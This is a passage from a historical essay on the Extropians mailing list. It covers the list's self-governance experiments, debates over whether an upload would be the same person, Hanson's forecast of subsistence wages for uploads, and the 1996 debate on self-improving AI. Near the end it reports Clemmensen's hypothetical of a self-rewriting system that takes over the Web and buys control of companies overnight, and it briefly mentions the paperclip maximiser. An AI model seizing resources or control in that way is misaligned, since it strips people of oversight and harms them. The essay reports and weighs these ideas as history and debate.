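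Several regulars continued to work together. Bostrom and Sandberg were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Drexler, whose books they had debated on the list, later joined them as a senior research fellow working on AI risk, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. *The Future Is Extropian* summarises a 2025 essay by the list's 1996 administrator, who was David McFadzean. From 2001 to 2003 he worked at an AI company with Peter Voss and Shane Legg, and Legg later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. The essay presents McFadzean's own philosophy as an heir to extropianism, so he has a motive to credit the list with a great deal of influence.

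More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More met online in January 2026 to argue about AI again. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky predicted human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods. Max More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, which might prevent deaths from ageing. His position has changed far less than Yudkowsky's. He is now at Biostasis Technologies, according to Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*.

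At the same meeting, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have invented the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips from our atoms. Bostrom made the example famous, and *The Misfit Prodigy*, a later profile, credits it to him. If people who were there cannot settle who invented such a well-known idea, the origins of less famous ones will usually be harder to establish.

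Some participants, including Clemmensen, Brown, den Otter and Lyle Burkhead, made many of the arguments but did not build careers on them. "Billy Brown" is too common a name to trace with confidence, and den Otter usually gave only a surname. In April 1999, in *Re: LIST: the Gooies*, Burkhead answered Yudkowsky's fear that self-copying machines would wipe out humanity by pointing out that most species die out eventually. Burkhead left one trace outside the list, an essay called "Nanotechnology without Genies", which Hughes included in his bibliography.

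## How did the list govern its own arguments?

Many of the early members distrusted government, and they tried to run the list without a government. David Friedman, whose *The Machinery of Freedom* was on the reading list, had argued that private firms could supply law and compete for customers. A mailing list was a low-risk place to try the idea, because the worst that most members could do was waste one another's time or start a flame war, an exchange of insults that draws in more and more people.

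### Privately produced law

Members called their scheme for governing the list Privately Produced Law, or PPL. Harvey Newstrom, the first member to pay for a subscription, described it in *Re: Improving the list* (1999). Nobody would be in charge of the list. Each subscriber would join a group with its own rules, also called a PPL. Anyone with a grievance would take it to their group, which would negotiate with the other person's group. According to the welcome message, anyone could form a PPL at any time.

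Newstrom tried to form a PPL. The Extropy Institute would not set up a group for a man nobody knew, and Newstrom, by his own account "quite a jerk about it", insisted that it either do so or stop sending out the message. He eventually admitted that he didn't want a PPL and was only making a point. Most of the others did not want one either, but they were sure they did not want to be under anyone else's. The Institute finally declared itself the default PPL for everybody and ruled that new ones needed the approval of the existing ones, which made it very close to a government.

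Tim May did set up a legal system of his own. May (1997), in *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, recalled that he was its only member, so no other group's judgment could bind him, and that nothing in the list's rules forbade this. His system may have been the one other PPL that Newstrom remembered. It exposed a gap in the design, because people who can choose their own court have little reason to choose one that might rule against them.

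By 1994 the working system looked more like an ordinary court. Ray Cromwell, who co-wrote the list's software, described it to outsiders in a May 1994 message quoted in *Extropians Justice*. A member who felt insulted could "press charges" and present evidence. The offender usually got a warning, and after three warnings lost the right to post for 24 to 72 hours. Cromwell said the list had needed these rules because it was averaging 150 to 300 messages a day, most of them written by a handful of people.

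The one expulsion Cromwell described was that of James Donald, who he wrote had faked the headers of a message so that it seemed to come from Perry Metzger. Members paid to post, so a forger also spent the victim's credit. Cromwell insisted that forgery was the only reason for the expulsion, though he also called it the "final act" that led to it. May had seen the forged message but could not say who sent it.

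May thought the legal code had started more flame wars than it stopped. He blamed it for dozens, because members filed charges and countercharges and then argued in public about the verdicts. He had a similar complaint about bets, the list's usual way to settle factual disputes. According to Cromwell, a bet forced somebody to look up the citation. May had mostly seen bets start a second argument about the terms, the judge and who would hold the money. He remembered one bet involving Robin Hanson that went fairly well, in which the loser admitted defeat and may have paid. If members could not agree on how to judge a bet about a citation, they were unlikely to agree on how to judge one about what a superintelligence would do in thirty years.

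### Ratings, quotas and a market in reputations

The list's software also let members block messages without a court. A subscriber could send the command "::exclude" to stop receiving a thread or a particular person's messages, and could still request a single message from someone they had excluded. The filters used computing time, which May gave as part of the reason for the subscription fee.

In the more ambitious reputation market, members bought and sold shares in people's reputations, in topics such as "crypto anarchy" and in claims about the future. They paid in "thornes", a currency named after the programmer who got most of the code running. May spent his first allotment on shares in himself, which raised their price. He then paid an uninterested member $15 for their thornes and bought more shares. He had the largest portfolio on the list when he left.

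Members also tried rating one another's posts and limiting how many a person could write. In 1996 May dismissed these measures as "all failures and cures that were worse than the problem". His main evidence was that designing the systems took up much of the list's traffic, and that members then posted more off-topic messages while they probed for weaknesses. Cromwell's account of the forgery mentions a "daily posting quota", which confirms that the software could enforce one, but not that anyone ever set it low enough to matter.

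May was not a neutral witness. He wrote in 1997 to talk the Cypherpunks out of trying something similar, and he had helped to wreck two of the experiments. But Newstrom, who regretted that private law had failed, gave much the same account.

Greg Burch, a lawyer and director of the Institute, gave a different explanation in a message of 28 February 1999. He argued that the ideas had never had a fair trial, because part-time volunteers could not keep the custom software running or settle disputes quickly enough. Burch admitted that he had not been on the list at its start. He was probably right about the software, since he reported that its breakdowns led the list to switch to a standard program. His argument about the law is less convincing. More money would have bought faster judges, but it would not have settled who was allowed to appoint them, which was the central question in Newstrom's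 and May's cases.

### Why the list went quiet

At 150 messages a day, the lower of Cromwell's figures, the list carried more than a thousand a week. The report Wilson forwarded in June 1994 shows only 24 messages. Its heading covers twelve days, from 23 May to 3 June, but its averages are based on seven, so the true rate was two or three messages a day, a fall of about 98%. Nobody sent more than two messages, and 18 of the 21 posters sent only one, so there was probably little back-and-forth. Cromwell had remarked only weeks earlier, in May 1994, that things were "relatively calm now", which may have been mainly because hardly anyone was posting.

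May offered several reasons for the decline. In 1996 he mentioned failed attempts to reduce noise, his and Metzger's departures, and a report that members were putting their energy into the magazine. In 1997 he blamed the fee, but he had left the list in January 1994, after 19 months, so this explanation was also hearsay. He wrote only that he and Metzger each had his own reasons for leaving.

The departures probably did the most damage at first. If a handful of people wrote most of the messages, the list could lose most of its traffic when a few of them left, and the 1994 figures show no heavy posters. A daily quota can't explain their absence, because no plausible quota would limit people to two messages a week. The fee and the unreliable software better explain why nobody replaced the missing writers. May had heard by January 1997 that the fee was gone and that traffic was back to about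 40 messages a day. That is consistent with the fee having kept people away, but the list also opened to the public and changed its software at about the time it became free, so it is unclear which change revived the traffic.

### Greg Burch's rules

By October 1996, all that remained of private law was a line in McFadzean's welcome file about a "private legal code", with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals. A member who answered an insult in public to defend their honour also broke the rules. In April 1997 a member reposted the same text as a reminder.

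Another rule in the file, that the list was not for "debating the basics", bore more directly on the debates about AI. Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect the others to refute and then ignore them. Regulars could therefore argue about further questions without defending their starting points to every newcomer, but the rule also shielded those starting points from criticism. In May 1998, More dropped the rule for the main list when he announced the separate list for members.

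On 22 August 1998 Burch posted new rules based on the Institute's ownership of the list. Anyone who subscribed accepted its terms. Burch welcomed good-natured humour but banned flame wars and "personalistic sarcasm, taunts and insults". The penalty was expulsion, which the Institute could impose at any time without notice.

As a courtesy, the Institute would first try to follow a complaint procedure. Any subscriber, or any two of the Institute's directors, could complain. The complainant had to identify the offending message and certify that they had tried in good faith to settle the matter privately, and the Institute would ignore a complaint that lacked either. To make private settlement possible, subscribers agreed to let one another email them about quarrels for as long as they stayed on the list. On receiving a valid complaint, the Institute would write to both sides and look for a settlement.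 If that failed, it would either expel the accused or tell the complainant that it would do nothing.

The losing side could appeal to a panel of Institute members who were neither directors nor officers. The panel's decision was final. The Institute chose its members, but might report that it could not find enough volunteers to form one. Burch said subscribers had no right to insist on any of these steps.

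These rules were much simpler than the old charter, so an unpaid staff could apply them. But they provided no penalty short of expulsion, whereas the 1994 code had warnings and short suspensions. They also covered only manners, so a member who wrote forty polite messages a day on one subject broke no rule.

### The gun moratorium of June 1999

Both gaps mattered within a year. In early June 1999 a few members filled the list with an argument about gun control that was partly about human nature. One of them, Dwayne, thought people should learn to control themselves before "throwing heavy weapons about", and another replied that extropians were generally optimistic about mankind's future.

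On 10 June Burch announced that guns would be off-topic for two weeks from 12 June, and that anyone who raised them would be removed from the list for three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already welcomed the idea in *Re: META: List discipline*. He wanted Burch to word the ruling generally enough to reuse, and to enforce a limit on "non-novel argument about the fundamentals", which was close to the rule More had dropped the year before. Joe Dees, one of the main participants in the gun argument, continued it in that thread, replying that he hoped the right of violent criminals, children and the insane to own guns was not one of those fundamentals.

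From 15 June, Newstrom took it upon himself to point out what he saw as violations, replying to several members by quoting the ban above their own words. He told Mark Phillips, who had written about criminals' access to guns, "I hope you resubscribe in September." He also cited Michael Lorrey and, for a message of 15 June, den Otter. Both had posted in a thread that began as "High-tech weaponry", where den Otter was proposing a technical improvement. By then somebody had replaced the "u" in "gun" with an asterisk in the subject line. The ban was meant for a political quarrel, but Newstrom was applying it to an engineering discussion, and it could have removed den Otter, one of the main voices on AI, for three months.

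In *Thank you*, More (1999) promised that he and Burch would not back down, but conceded that enforcement was harder than it looked and that some of the accused had appealed. On 18 June Burch explained the delay. He had not wanted to expel everyone who had typed the word "guns", so he had considered the ban's purpose and what each person had known and intended. Newstrom complained that Burch was turning simple moderation into a "full-blown court drama". Burch answered that Newstrom had revived private prosecution, an old custom of English law that some extropians admired. He agreed that the Institute could do as it liked with its own property, but he thought members would leave if it acted unfairly, so libertarians in particular should value due process.

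Dees lost his place on the list. Two years later, Lorrey recalled that Burch had removed Dees for one month, not the three months announced. Dees first denied it, then agreed that he had been "bounced" and added that Lorrey had barely escaped being removed too. Neither mentioned what happened to Phillips or den Otter.

### Whether people argued differently

A new version of the rules followed in August 2000, in a message listed in the archive's index as "Updated Welcome Message/List Rules--please read". More (2000) quoted its opening that November in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, during a dispute over astrology and mysticism. The message invited scientific, philosophical, artistic and other perspectives on the future, an invitation that More interpreted more broadly than Yudkowsky did. More agreed that astrology did not belong on the list but was willing to hear about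 meditation.

That month the Institute also began requiring a real name and telephone number from new subscribers who were not its members. Critics saw this as a betrayal of spontaneous order. Max More replied that simple ground rules were "*crucial* to spontaneous order, not contrary to it", and compared an unruly stranger to a guest who smashes the furniture. People could still post under a pseudonym if one or two officials knew who they were.

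Rules against insults depended on someone's willingness to apply them. A year later members were insulting one another again, and the first rule then in force allowed the Institute to remove them without notice. In *List Rules Part 1* (2001) the list's administrator, Shaun Russell, wrote that he was unhappy about the attacks but saw no need for "administrative force". If he had seen a need, he would have passed the matter to More, Burch and the board. One subscriber objected that members should enforce the rule more actively, and called for a formal poll.

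The gun argument continued after the moratorium. The index for August 2000 includes "GUNS: Brady Law Has Not Affected Homicide Rates" and "gun issue trolling". In January 2001, during a second flare-up, Michael Butler called the dispute between Lorrey and Dees "rather a set-piece by now", but he thought the subject mattered because people's views on guns were relevant to how they would handle far more dangerous tools, including advanced nanotechnology. *Some Thoughts on List Governance*, from about the same time, asked members to treat the "single-issue obsessive" as a test of their own rationality and not reply. In June 2001 Lorrey and Dees were still arguing about guns, and now also about whether More's second ban had expired.

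The penalties therefore stopped particular people for a while, but the two best-documented offenders came back with the same arguments and the same tone. The evidence overrepresents offenders, because a member who read the rules and deleted an angry draft left no record. More did thank "the great majority" for keeping to the moratorium. Technical discussion also continued during the quarrels. The index that lists the gun threads of August 2000 also lists "How to build a Mind", "Paths to nanotech" and a thread on AI and mathematical proof.

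## What did members expect if people could be copied into computers?

Members hoped that uploading would let them live for centuries, think faster and keep spare copies of themselves in case of accidents. They argued for years about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Robin Hanson was more interested in how uploads would affect the job market. He predicted that once anyone could duplicate a worker, wages would fall to about what it costs to run a copy.

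### Whether the upload would be the same person

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes someone the same person over time, and according to McClellan, Max More had gone to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on the subject. On the list, John K. Clark argued that a person is a pattern of information and survives in any material that carries the pattern. James Rogers thought that an upload would be a second stream of consciousness and that the first would stay behind in the brain. Clark (1996) replied on 1 November 1996 that people do not have memories and thoughts, but are memories and thoughts: "I say we are an adjective". He wrote that placing consciousness in one brain was like placing speed in one racing car and concluding that no other car could go equally fast.

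Clark defined death as having a last thought, so he believed that nobody had died if their thoughts continued somewhere. Harvey Newstrom, who had a twin brother, wrote that he would still not want to die even if someone reset his twin's brain to match his own exactly. Clark replied in *The Copy Paradox* (November 1997) that a twin was not nearly good enough, and neither was an exact copy made an hour earlier. He wanted one made "right now", which for a human being meant within a second or two.

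That condition matters a great deal if the original survives. Suppose a clinic scans a patient at noon and starts the copy, but the patient is still alive at one o'clock. By Clark's reasoning, the two were one person at noon, but each has since had an hour of experience that the other lacks. If the clinic then kills the patient, the patient's thoughts from that hour are lost, and Clark would have to call that a death. Under his theory, someone whom the scan destroys instantly survives as the copy, but the copy does almost nothing for an original who lives on even briefly.

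Newstrom put the same problem to Hal Finney, asking whether he would become a slave, or take a pay cut, if he knew that his copy was free or on full salary. Finney said no, because the two minds would no longer match. He would accept being put to sleep, copied and destroyed before waking, since the original would then have no experience that the copy lacked. He asked Newstrom in turn whether an upload would die each time someone paused its program, or saved it and reloaded it on a different computer.

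Randall R. Randall thought that survival required continuity of consciousness, and that without it an upload might be a new mind with a dead person's memories. Clark pointed out that if someone stopped your brain for a billion years and restarted it, you would notice no gap. In July 1998 Randall replied that this assumed the point in dispute, that the restarted mind was the same one.

Clark then imagined an exact duplicate of the Earth, synchronized with ours. On each planet a gunman threatens a John Clark, and neither Clark knows that the other exists. One gun goes off and the other misfires. Clark concluded that nobody had died. "But if no one died, who is that dead guy?" Randall asked. Under Clark's theory, the only possible answer is that a corpse does not have to be a dead person.

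Randall's view is easier to apply when the original survives. The original's consciousness never stopped, so he is still the same person, and the copy is somebody new. Randall later wrote that if you killed the copy, he would go on living. He struggled to explain ordinary interruptions in consciousness, and admitted that he did not know whether his six-year-old self was dead. In December 2000 a member called Emlyn suggested replacing the brain gradually, like an axe that gets a new head and then a new handle. Another subscriber preferred this method because there would never be two people at once. Emlyn had already noticed the drawback that a backup would not help the original.

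Newstrom believed that a copy of a person was someone else. In *This is just a copy* (1998), Clark quotes his description of an original and a copy as two separate but identical people, and asks how they could be both separate and identical. Clark and Newstrom then imagined two copies in a perfectly symmetrical room, where nothing could make their experiences differ, and Clark explained what would happen if one copy moved the table.

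Newstrom held that if the original survives, there are two people, and destroying either one kills a person. In May 2000 he also noticed that Clark's argument was circular. The original can have the copy's thoughts only if they are the same person, which is what Clark was trying to prove. But the same day, Newstrom conceded that copies kept in step, which Eugene Leitl had compared to mirrored servers, would be one system with redundant parts, so that deleting one would kill nobody. Ten days later, Newstrom thought that he and Clark agreed on the physics and differed only about words. That was nearly true of copies, since both men would accept the loss of a perfectly synchronised spare but not of one that had begun to live its own life.

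Joe Jenkins treated identity as a matter of degree. In August 1998, his *Uploading* (Jenkins, 1998) defended a plan to make temporary copies of oneself for ten hours of dull work, after which the copies would end themselves and only the original would continue. He compared the copies' loss to accepting $10,000 from a doctor to have ten hours of memory erased. Clark thought several hours were too much to lose, and told Jenkins he would rather the other fellow blew his brains out, whether he himself was labelled the original or the copy. Jenkins was so surprised that he wondered, apparently as a joke, whether Clark had sold the private key that proved his messages were his.

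Jenkins went further, saying that any version of himself less than a month old was clearly him, any version more than five years old was not, and the ones between were doubtful. He imagined himself, Clark and Randall on a crashing jet, all with week-old backups. Clark and Randall panic, while Jenkins jumps out to enjoy the fall. Finney found this "pretty reasonable". He expected that people who often made temporary copies would get used to ending them, much as they already get used to forgetting their last thoughts before sleep.

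The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the case against surviving uploading. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), published in a book Damien Broderick co-edited, he imagines a scan that leaves the original, BioDave, unharmed and creates an upload, DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is still Dave and DigiDave is not. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is unclear why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

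Newstrom could accept the whole argument. Clark would reject its first step, at least at the instant of copying. Another response is Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, which Tony Hollick had pointed the list to in June 1997. On this theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them, which would be DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. Its weakness is that it makes your survival depend on whether somebody else exists. Chalmers leaned towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but was unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

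In September 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky, impatient with the philosophical debate, proposed that a few volunteers upload first and find out for everyone else, since 6,000 people were dying every hour anyway. The experiment would show whether uploads behaved normally, but not whether the volunteers had survived. Clark and Rogers had already agreed that an upload would believe it was the original, so the uploads would report success either way.

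### Hanson's argument about wages

On 15 July 1998 Newstrom insisted that people had to know whether uploading was life extension or "instant death" before they tried it. Hanson thought Newstrom was dwelling on an unusual case. He argued that the first uploads would probably be cryonics patients with no working body to return to, and that mature technology would probably leave the original brain intact. He also thought some people would make great sacrifices to create an upload even if they regarded it as someone else. He asked whether the list could "get past this endless agonizing" and think about the world that uploads would live in. His economic argument did not depend on who was right about identity, because it required only a few people willing to make copies.

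Hanson had first made the argument before the list existed, in *Down and Out in Nanoland* (1990), a message to a public discussion group on nanotechnology. He claimed that "most people may be living near the edge of poverty" once minds could multiply faster than wealth. These people would have most of their capital tied up in their own bodies and would live in fear of bankruptcy, which would mean erasure. He asked readers to tell him where the argument went wrong.

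The full version of *If Uploads Come First* appeared in *Extropy* in 1994. In it, Hanson (1994) thanked Finney, More, Nick Szabo, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge for comments on drafts, and credited earlier discussions with Tim May, Perry Metzger and others, many of them on the list. The article is therefore rare public evidence of what members discussed during the list's private years.

Hanson assumed that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone understood intelligence well enough to program it. Scientists might still learn how each small part of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to its neighbours. They could then record every part of one person's brain and run the whole brain as a program. Hanson compared this to moving software to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the software works. His view that AI would be hard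 to program came from nine years of research in the field, and he acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed.

An upload needs no childhood or schooling, so a copy of a skilled worker can start earning at once. Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. The original keeps her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy starts with nothing. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, and she might agree even if it had to borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. A few such lawyers are enough to drive the wage down to the lowest that any one of them will accept, and most contract lawyers could end up as copies of that one.

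As an example with invented numbers, not Hanson's, suppose 1,000 workers earn $50,000 a year each, a copy costs $5,000 a year to run, and employers always spend a total of $50 million a year on this kind of work.

| Workers, including copies | Yearly wage | Left after a copy's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| 2,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| 5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

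Each new copy earns more than it costs to run until there are 10,000 workers. At that point, employers get ten times as much work for the same money. Lenders who paid for the early copies have collected part of the surplus, and the $50 million pays for computers, power and space. The original 1,000 humans cannot live on $5,000 a year, so they need some other income.

Fixing the wage bill simplifies the arithmetic. If employers spent more as labour got cheaper, there would be more than 10,000 workers, but the wage would still end up at $5,000. Hanson made a similar point in July 1998, when Broderick suggested that everything depended on whether an upload needed a supercomputer or a brain the size of a grain of sand. Hanson replied that the hardware would affect the initial number of uploads, but that the main prediction, subsistence wages, "remains unchanged".

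The running cost is only a lower limit on wages, and most people today would refuse to work for so little. Hanson expected the uploads who accepted low pay to multiply and the rest to become a shrinking minority. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who valued life even when it was hard. Over many rounds of copying, the uploads who invested best would win out. Those who copied themselves just for pleasure would eventually run out of money.

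Hanson also expected selection to favour uploads who thought a copy's death was no worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. An upload who shared Jenkins's attitude to ten lost hours could take temporary jobs that an upload who shared Clark's attitude would refuse, so Jenkins's attitude would spread whether or not it was correct.

Hanson argued that humans who owned capital would do well. Total wealth would rise, and people with a share of everything, including the firms that lent to uploads, could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". He advised readers to buy mutual funds and property and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. In September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), he told the list that a formal model had confirmed the basic picture for both uploads and AIs. Growth could easily become ten times faster or more,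 while wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

At least one member seems to have had a similar idea independently. In October 1997 a subscriber using the name YakWaxx described an economy in which people sell copies of themselves, and Sandberg referred him to Hanson's article. "And here's me thinking I'm original," YakWaxx replied. Sandberg told him that his thinking had been original, and that the article did not include selling copies of parts of minds.

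### What members objected to

Robert Bradbury doubted that companies would benefit much from uploads. In July 2000 he asked what good 15,000 copies of one accountant would do him, and suggested that environmentalists might persuade customers to prefer services from "real" people. Hanson answered that copies only needed to be as good as humans to earn as much, and that preaching would not stop the shift to uploads when a human cost $50,000 a year and an upload $500. At $500 a copy, the $50 million in the illustration would support 100,000 workers.

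Other members wanted to limit reproduction. In September 1996, in a thread called "The Poor Masses", Sandberg wrote that nobody should reproduce unless they could guarantee their offspring a minimum of resources. He was sceptical of another poster's scheme for contagious nanotechnology that would prevent accidental conception, and expected libertarians to start "screaming 'Coercion!!!'" Damien Sullivan suggested a massive one-time redistribution of wealth, after which society could refuse to help any "excess children".

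Hara Ra thought the population problem would solve itself, because birth rates fall as countries get richer. Hanson replied that small groups with large families would eventually dominate, although the economy might grow faster than people could have children. He added that economic growth would not offer the same protection with uploads. Dan Clemmensen could not see why uploads would multiply faster than humans, and Hanson answered that digital minds "are easily copied".

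A voluntary rule like Sandberg's would protect wages only if everybody kept it, since any family that broke it would soon outnumber the rest. Hanson argued against a legal ban on the grounds that some country would allow uploading anyway, or people would do it in secret. He thought delay would also make matters worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first uploads could then fill almost every job at once. In a 2006 debate with Hughes on the World Transhumanist Association's list, he said that upload wages could stay far above the cost of making uploads only if governments prevented the vast majority of possible uploads from existing.

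The rights of copies were another difficulty. Jenkins worked out what would happen if 1,000 temporary copies of him refused to end themselves. All 1,001 versions would claim his house, his job and an equal share of his money, go to his family's house for Christmas, and post a total of 3,003 messages a day to his two mailing lists. Hanson had avoided this problem by assuming that the copy agrees to start with nothing, which is reasonable if the original can bind the copy in advance. But the copy remembers owning the house, and Clark would say it has as good a claim to it as anyone.

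Hanson wanted uploads to have a place in society. He warned against treating them as property or banishing them to space, because rebellions tend to come from groups that live apart from others. He noted that short people do not rise up and kill tall people in the night. In a footnote, he applied the same argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

In the 1996 thread, Tim Robbins objected to the idea of productive people supporting "millions of destitute loafers", who he said would just keep breeding. Uploads on subsistence wages would not be loafers, because they would all have jobs, but his worry about growing numbers applies even more strongly to them. Suppose donors in the illustration give every copy $1,000 a year. A copy can then get by on a wage of $4,000, so copying continues until there are 12,500 workers, each still living on $5,000. Unless the donors also limit copying, their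 gift increases the number of workers without making any of them richer.

Hanson wrote that poverty would not be bad from the uploads' point of view, because they had chosen to have many poor copies instead of one rich one. Finney replied on 15 July 2000 that each upload decides only how many copies of itself to make, and every new copy lowers the wages of the others. All of them might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand, but they could still end up with the million poor copies because each upload gained by adding one or two more.

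Hanson answered that this was true of any competition. He argued that when a price falls, buyers gain whatever sellers lose, and the extra workers are a net benefit. He thought people who disagreed were usually relying on an ethical rule that average wealth matters more than how many people get to live. He added that some redistribution would leave every creature better off, "upload or not".

This answers a complaint about total wealth, but Finney was asking about the uploads. The buyers gain what the uploads lose, and those buyers may be mostly humans. Two days later, in a reply to Bradbury, Hanson conceded that "typically such transfers are not arranged" and turned to private investment instead. That works for people who already own something. Someone whose only asset is the ability to work would have to sell a share of their future wages, which would be worth little if wages fell as Hanson's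 article predicted.

In 1994 Hanson had recommended taxing uploads and copies, if voters demanded action, and giving the money to those who lost out. He noted in a footnote that, if each copy were counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and argued for a guaranteed basic income and redistribution from the wealthy, whether human or upload. Hanson replied that he was making a forecast, not a recommendation, and asked Hughes who counted as poor. In the illustration, each of the 9,000 copies of one worker would be poorer than almost any human, but together they would earn $45 million a year.

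### *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded the article into a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, in which he called uploads "ems", short for emulations. He still predicted that wages would be near subsistence and that nearly all ems would be copies of a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans. He often based his descriptions of how ems would live on what humans do in similar situations.

The economist Bryan Caplan's standard first reaction to Hanson's research was "No way! Impossible!", according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), but he accepted much of the basic forecast. In an undated post on the economics site Econlib, he and Hanson agreed that the remaining humans would live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep going. Caplan disputed the details, asking on Econlib (2016) why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble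 workaholics with little personal life. If they did, most of the book's comparisons with ordinary people would be backwards. He also thought that Hanson's attempts to reassure readers backfired. A follow-up Econlib post quotes one of them, that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, had lived on subsistence wages too.

Caplan's question about robot-like workers is hard to dismiss because Hanson made much the same point in 1994, predicting that the first few uploads with "the most extreme values" would soon dominate. But Hanson also argued that people would understand too little about the brain to redesign it, so even the most obedient upload would start out with a human mind. He thought the desire for children would be among the hardest desires to remove, although raising them would rarely be profitable.

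## Would a mind able to improve itself outrun everyone else?

Hanson's uploads could multiply but not redesign themselves. Dan Clemmensen expected superintelligence to come from computers, which people understand much better than brains. He thought a mind built partly from computers would keep rewriting itself, get better at it each time, and leave the rest of the world far behind. He and Hanson argued about this through September and October 1996, and in November Yudkowsky defended a more extreme version of Clemmensen's view. Hanson agreed that improvements would feed back into further improvements, but doubted that this would make progress explode.

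### Clemmensen's self-programming mind

Clemmensen wrote an essay on the subject in April 1996 and later lost it. Broderick (2002), in *Paths to the Singularity*, reposted it from a copy he had kept. Clemmensen thought the first superintelligence would probably be one or more people working closely with a computer, together slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human. Clemmensen used "intelligence" to mean "technical creativity". The people would set goals and recognise patterns, and they would need only a screen, a joystick and a microphone to connect to the machine. The combination would rewrite its software until it made the best possible use of every computer on the internet. Then it would buy control of companies and order more machines.

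In September, members of the list were discussing in a thread called "Darwinian Extropy" why no superintelligence seemed to have colonised the universe. Sandberg complained that members always imagined a workstation at MIT transcending overnight. He expected a succession of better and better minds, so a superintelligence would arrive in a world already full of lesser ones. Clemmensen replied on 10 September that superintelligence was more likely to begin with an experimenter and a workstation. They would already be trying to build a superintelligence, so they would put any gain in ability straight back into that task.

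Hanson answered two days later that people, companies and nations can all change themselves quickly, but "*Useful* rapid change is a lot harder". He asked why this case should be different. On 22 September Clemmensen replied that "the SI can understand itself and it can reprogram itself", while people and organisations cannot.

That evening Hanson asked why a superintelligence should understand itself any better than we understand ourselves, and added that understanding might not lead to much improvement. Clemmensen replied within hours that attempts to improve human cognition have no firm basis because nobody understands the basics of how it works. He wrote that engineers do understand the basics of machine computation, and that a superintelligence could understand them too.

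This is only half an answer, because an engineer can know exactly how a processor adds two numbers without knowing why a large program running on it makes good decisions. And in Clemmensen's scenario, part of the mind is a human brain, which would be as hard to understand as ever. Leitl had a better reply to Hanson's question. He thought complete self-understanding was impossible but also unnecessary, because a system could improve itself by "digital evolution", generating many variants of a program and keeping the ones that work best. But someone still has to test the variants, which Hanson thought was the slow part.

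### The premise they disagreed about

Hanson compared a self-improving mind to the world economy. He wrote on 23 September that we understand the basics of an economy and can improve it, yet it does not explode, because good changes are hard to find and most bring only a small gain. He thought Clemmensen was imagining a long series of easy "big wins". Clemmensen agreed that he was, and argued that computers had doubled in capability every eighteen months for thirty years. He added that a company using its own computers to design the next generation was already a primitive version of what he had in mind.

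By early October Hanson was still asking for reasons. Clemmensen then reduced his case to four numbered steps, which in plainer words are:

1. The computer contributes substantially to the intelligence of the combined entity.
2. Computers are improving exponentially, much faster than other technologies have.
3. A more intelligent entity can develop ways of raising intelligence faster than a less intelligent one can.
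4. Therefore the entity is in a fast feedback loop.

Hanson had already accepted that the eighteen-month doubling would probably continue, and he wrote that both men had granted the existence of feedback "long ago". They disagreed about the third premise, specifically about how much more intelligence would speed up research. If it speeds up research only slightly, the premises support a feedback loop but not a fast one.

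Hanson had two reasons for thinking the effect was small. First, he argued that companies would pay more for high-IQ researchers if progress in computing depended heavily on researchers' IQ. In his view there were plenty of good ideas, the main expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out, and "raw smarts" helped only a little in picking the winners. Second, he wrote on 4 October that computers had improved at a roughly constant rate for about four decades, although the industry had grown enormously and its researchers had more knowledge and far better computers. Either these changes did not affect the rate, or computer design was getting harder just fast enough to cancel them out.

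The argument about pay is flawed because it compares humans only with one another. Clemmensen had pointed out on 2 October that nearly all humans fall within a narrow range of intelligence compared with other primates. He thought that an entity as far above the average human as the average human is above the average chimpanzee could take over the world. Hanson answered that Clemmensen must then believe in an effect that was weak among humans and strong somewhere above them, and asked at what level it would become strong.

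Clemmensen replied that it would begin with the first entity to which a computer contributed directly. The next day he described how this might happen. At 2 a.m., a student at MIT connects a decision-support program to a database about software. He has the combined system improve itself, then his operating system, then every workstation in the dormitory. By 6 a.m. he is running on the whole Web, and when the stock market closes he controls "a nice collection of companies".

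Hanson called this very unrealistic. He said people had used computers for half a century, with plenty of feedback, and nothing like it had happened. Clemmensen suggested that the internet had not yet reached a critical mass. Hanson replied on 14 October that machines had been joining the internet for a long time without any visible takeoff, and that the suggestion looked like wishful thinking.

The forty years of steady growth that Hanson cited could not rule out a threshold that nobody had crossed, but they gave Clemmensen no evidence for one. Clemmensen's position was also harder to defend because he had used the steady trend to show that big wins were common, while predicting that the trend was about to break.

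### Yudkowsky's argument from smarter beings

The November exchange started with Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which godlike Powers can exist only in certain zones of the galaxy. Yudkowsky thought real Powers would know everything we know and solve any problem we could. Crosby objected in *Zones of Thought* (1996) that this left no room for intermediate minds, such as a brain the size of Jupiter. He complained that too many people saw the change as "magical, effortless, sudden".

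On 13 November Yudkowsky asked how anyone could imagine that the Powers would get to an intermediate level "and just *stop* there". His argument was short:

1. A smarter being has a greater capacity to invent still smarter beings.
2. The beings it invents have a greater capacity again, and so on.
3. Therefore "everything goes to infinity".

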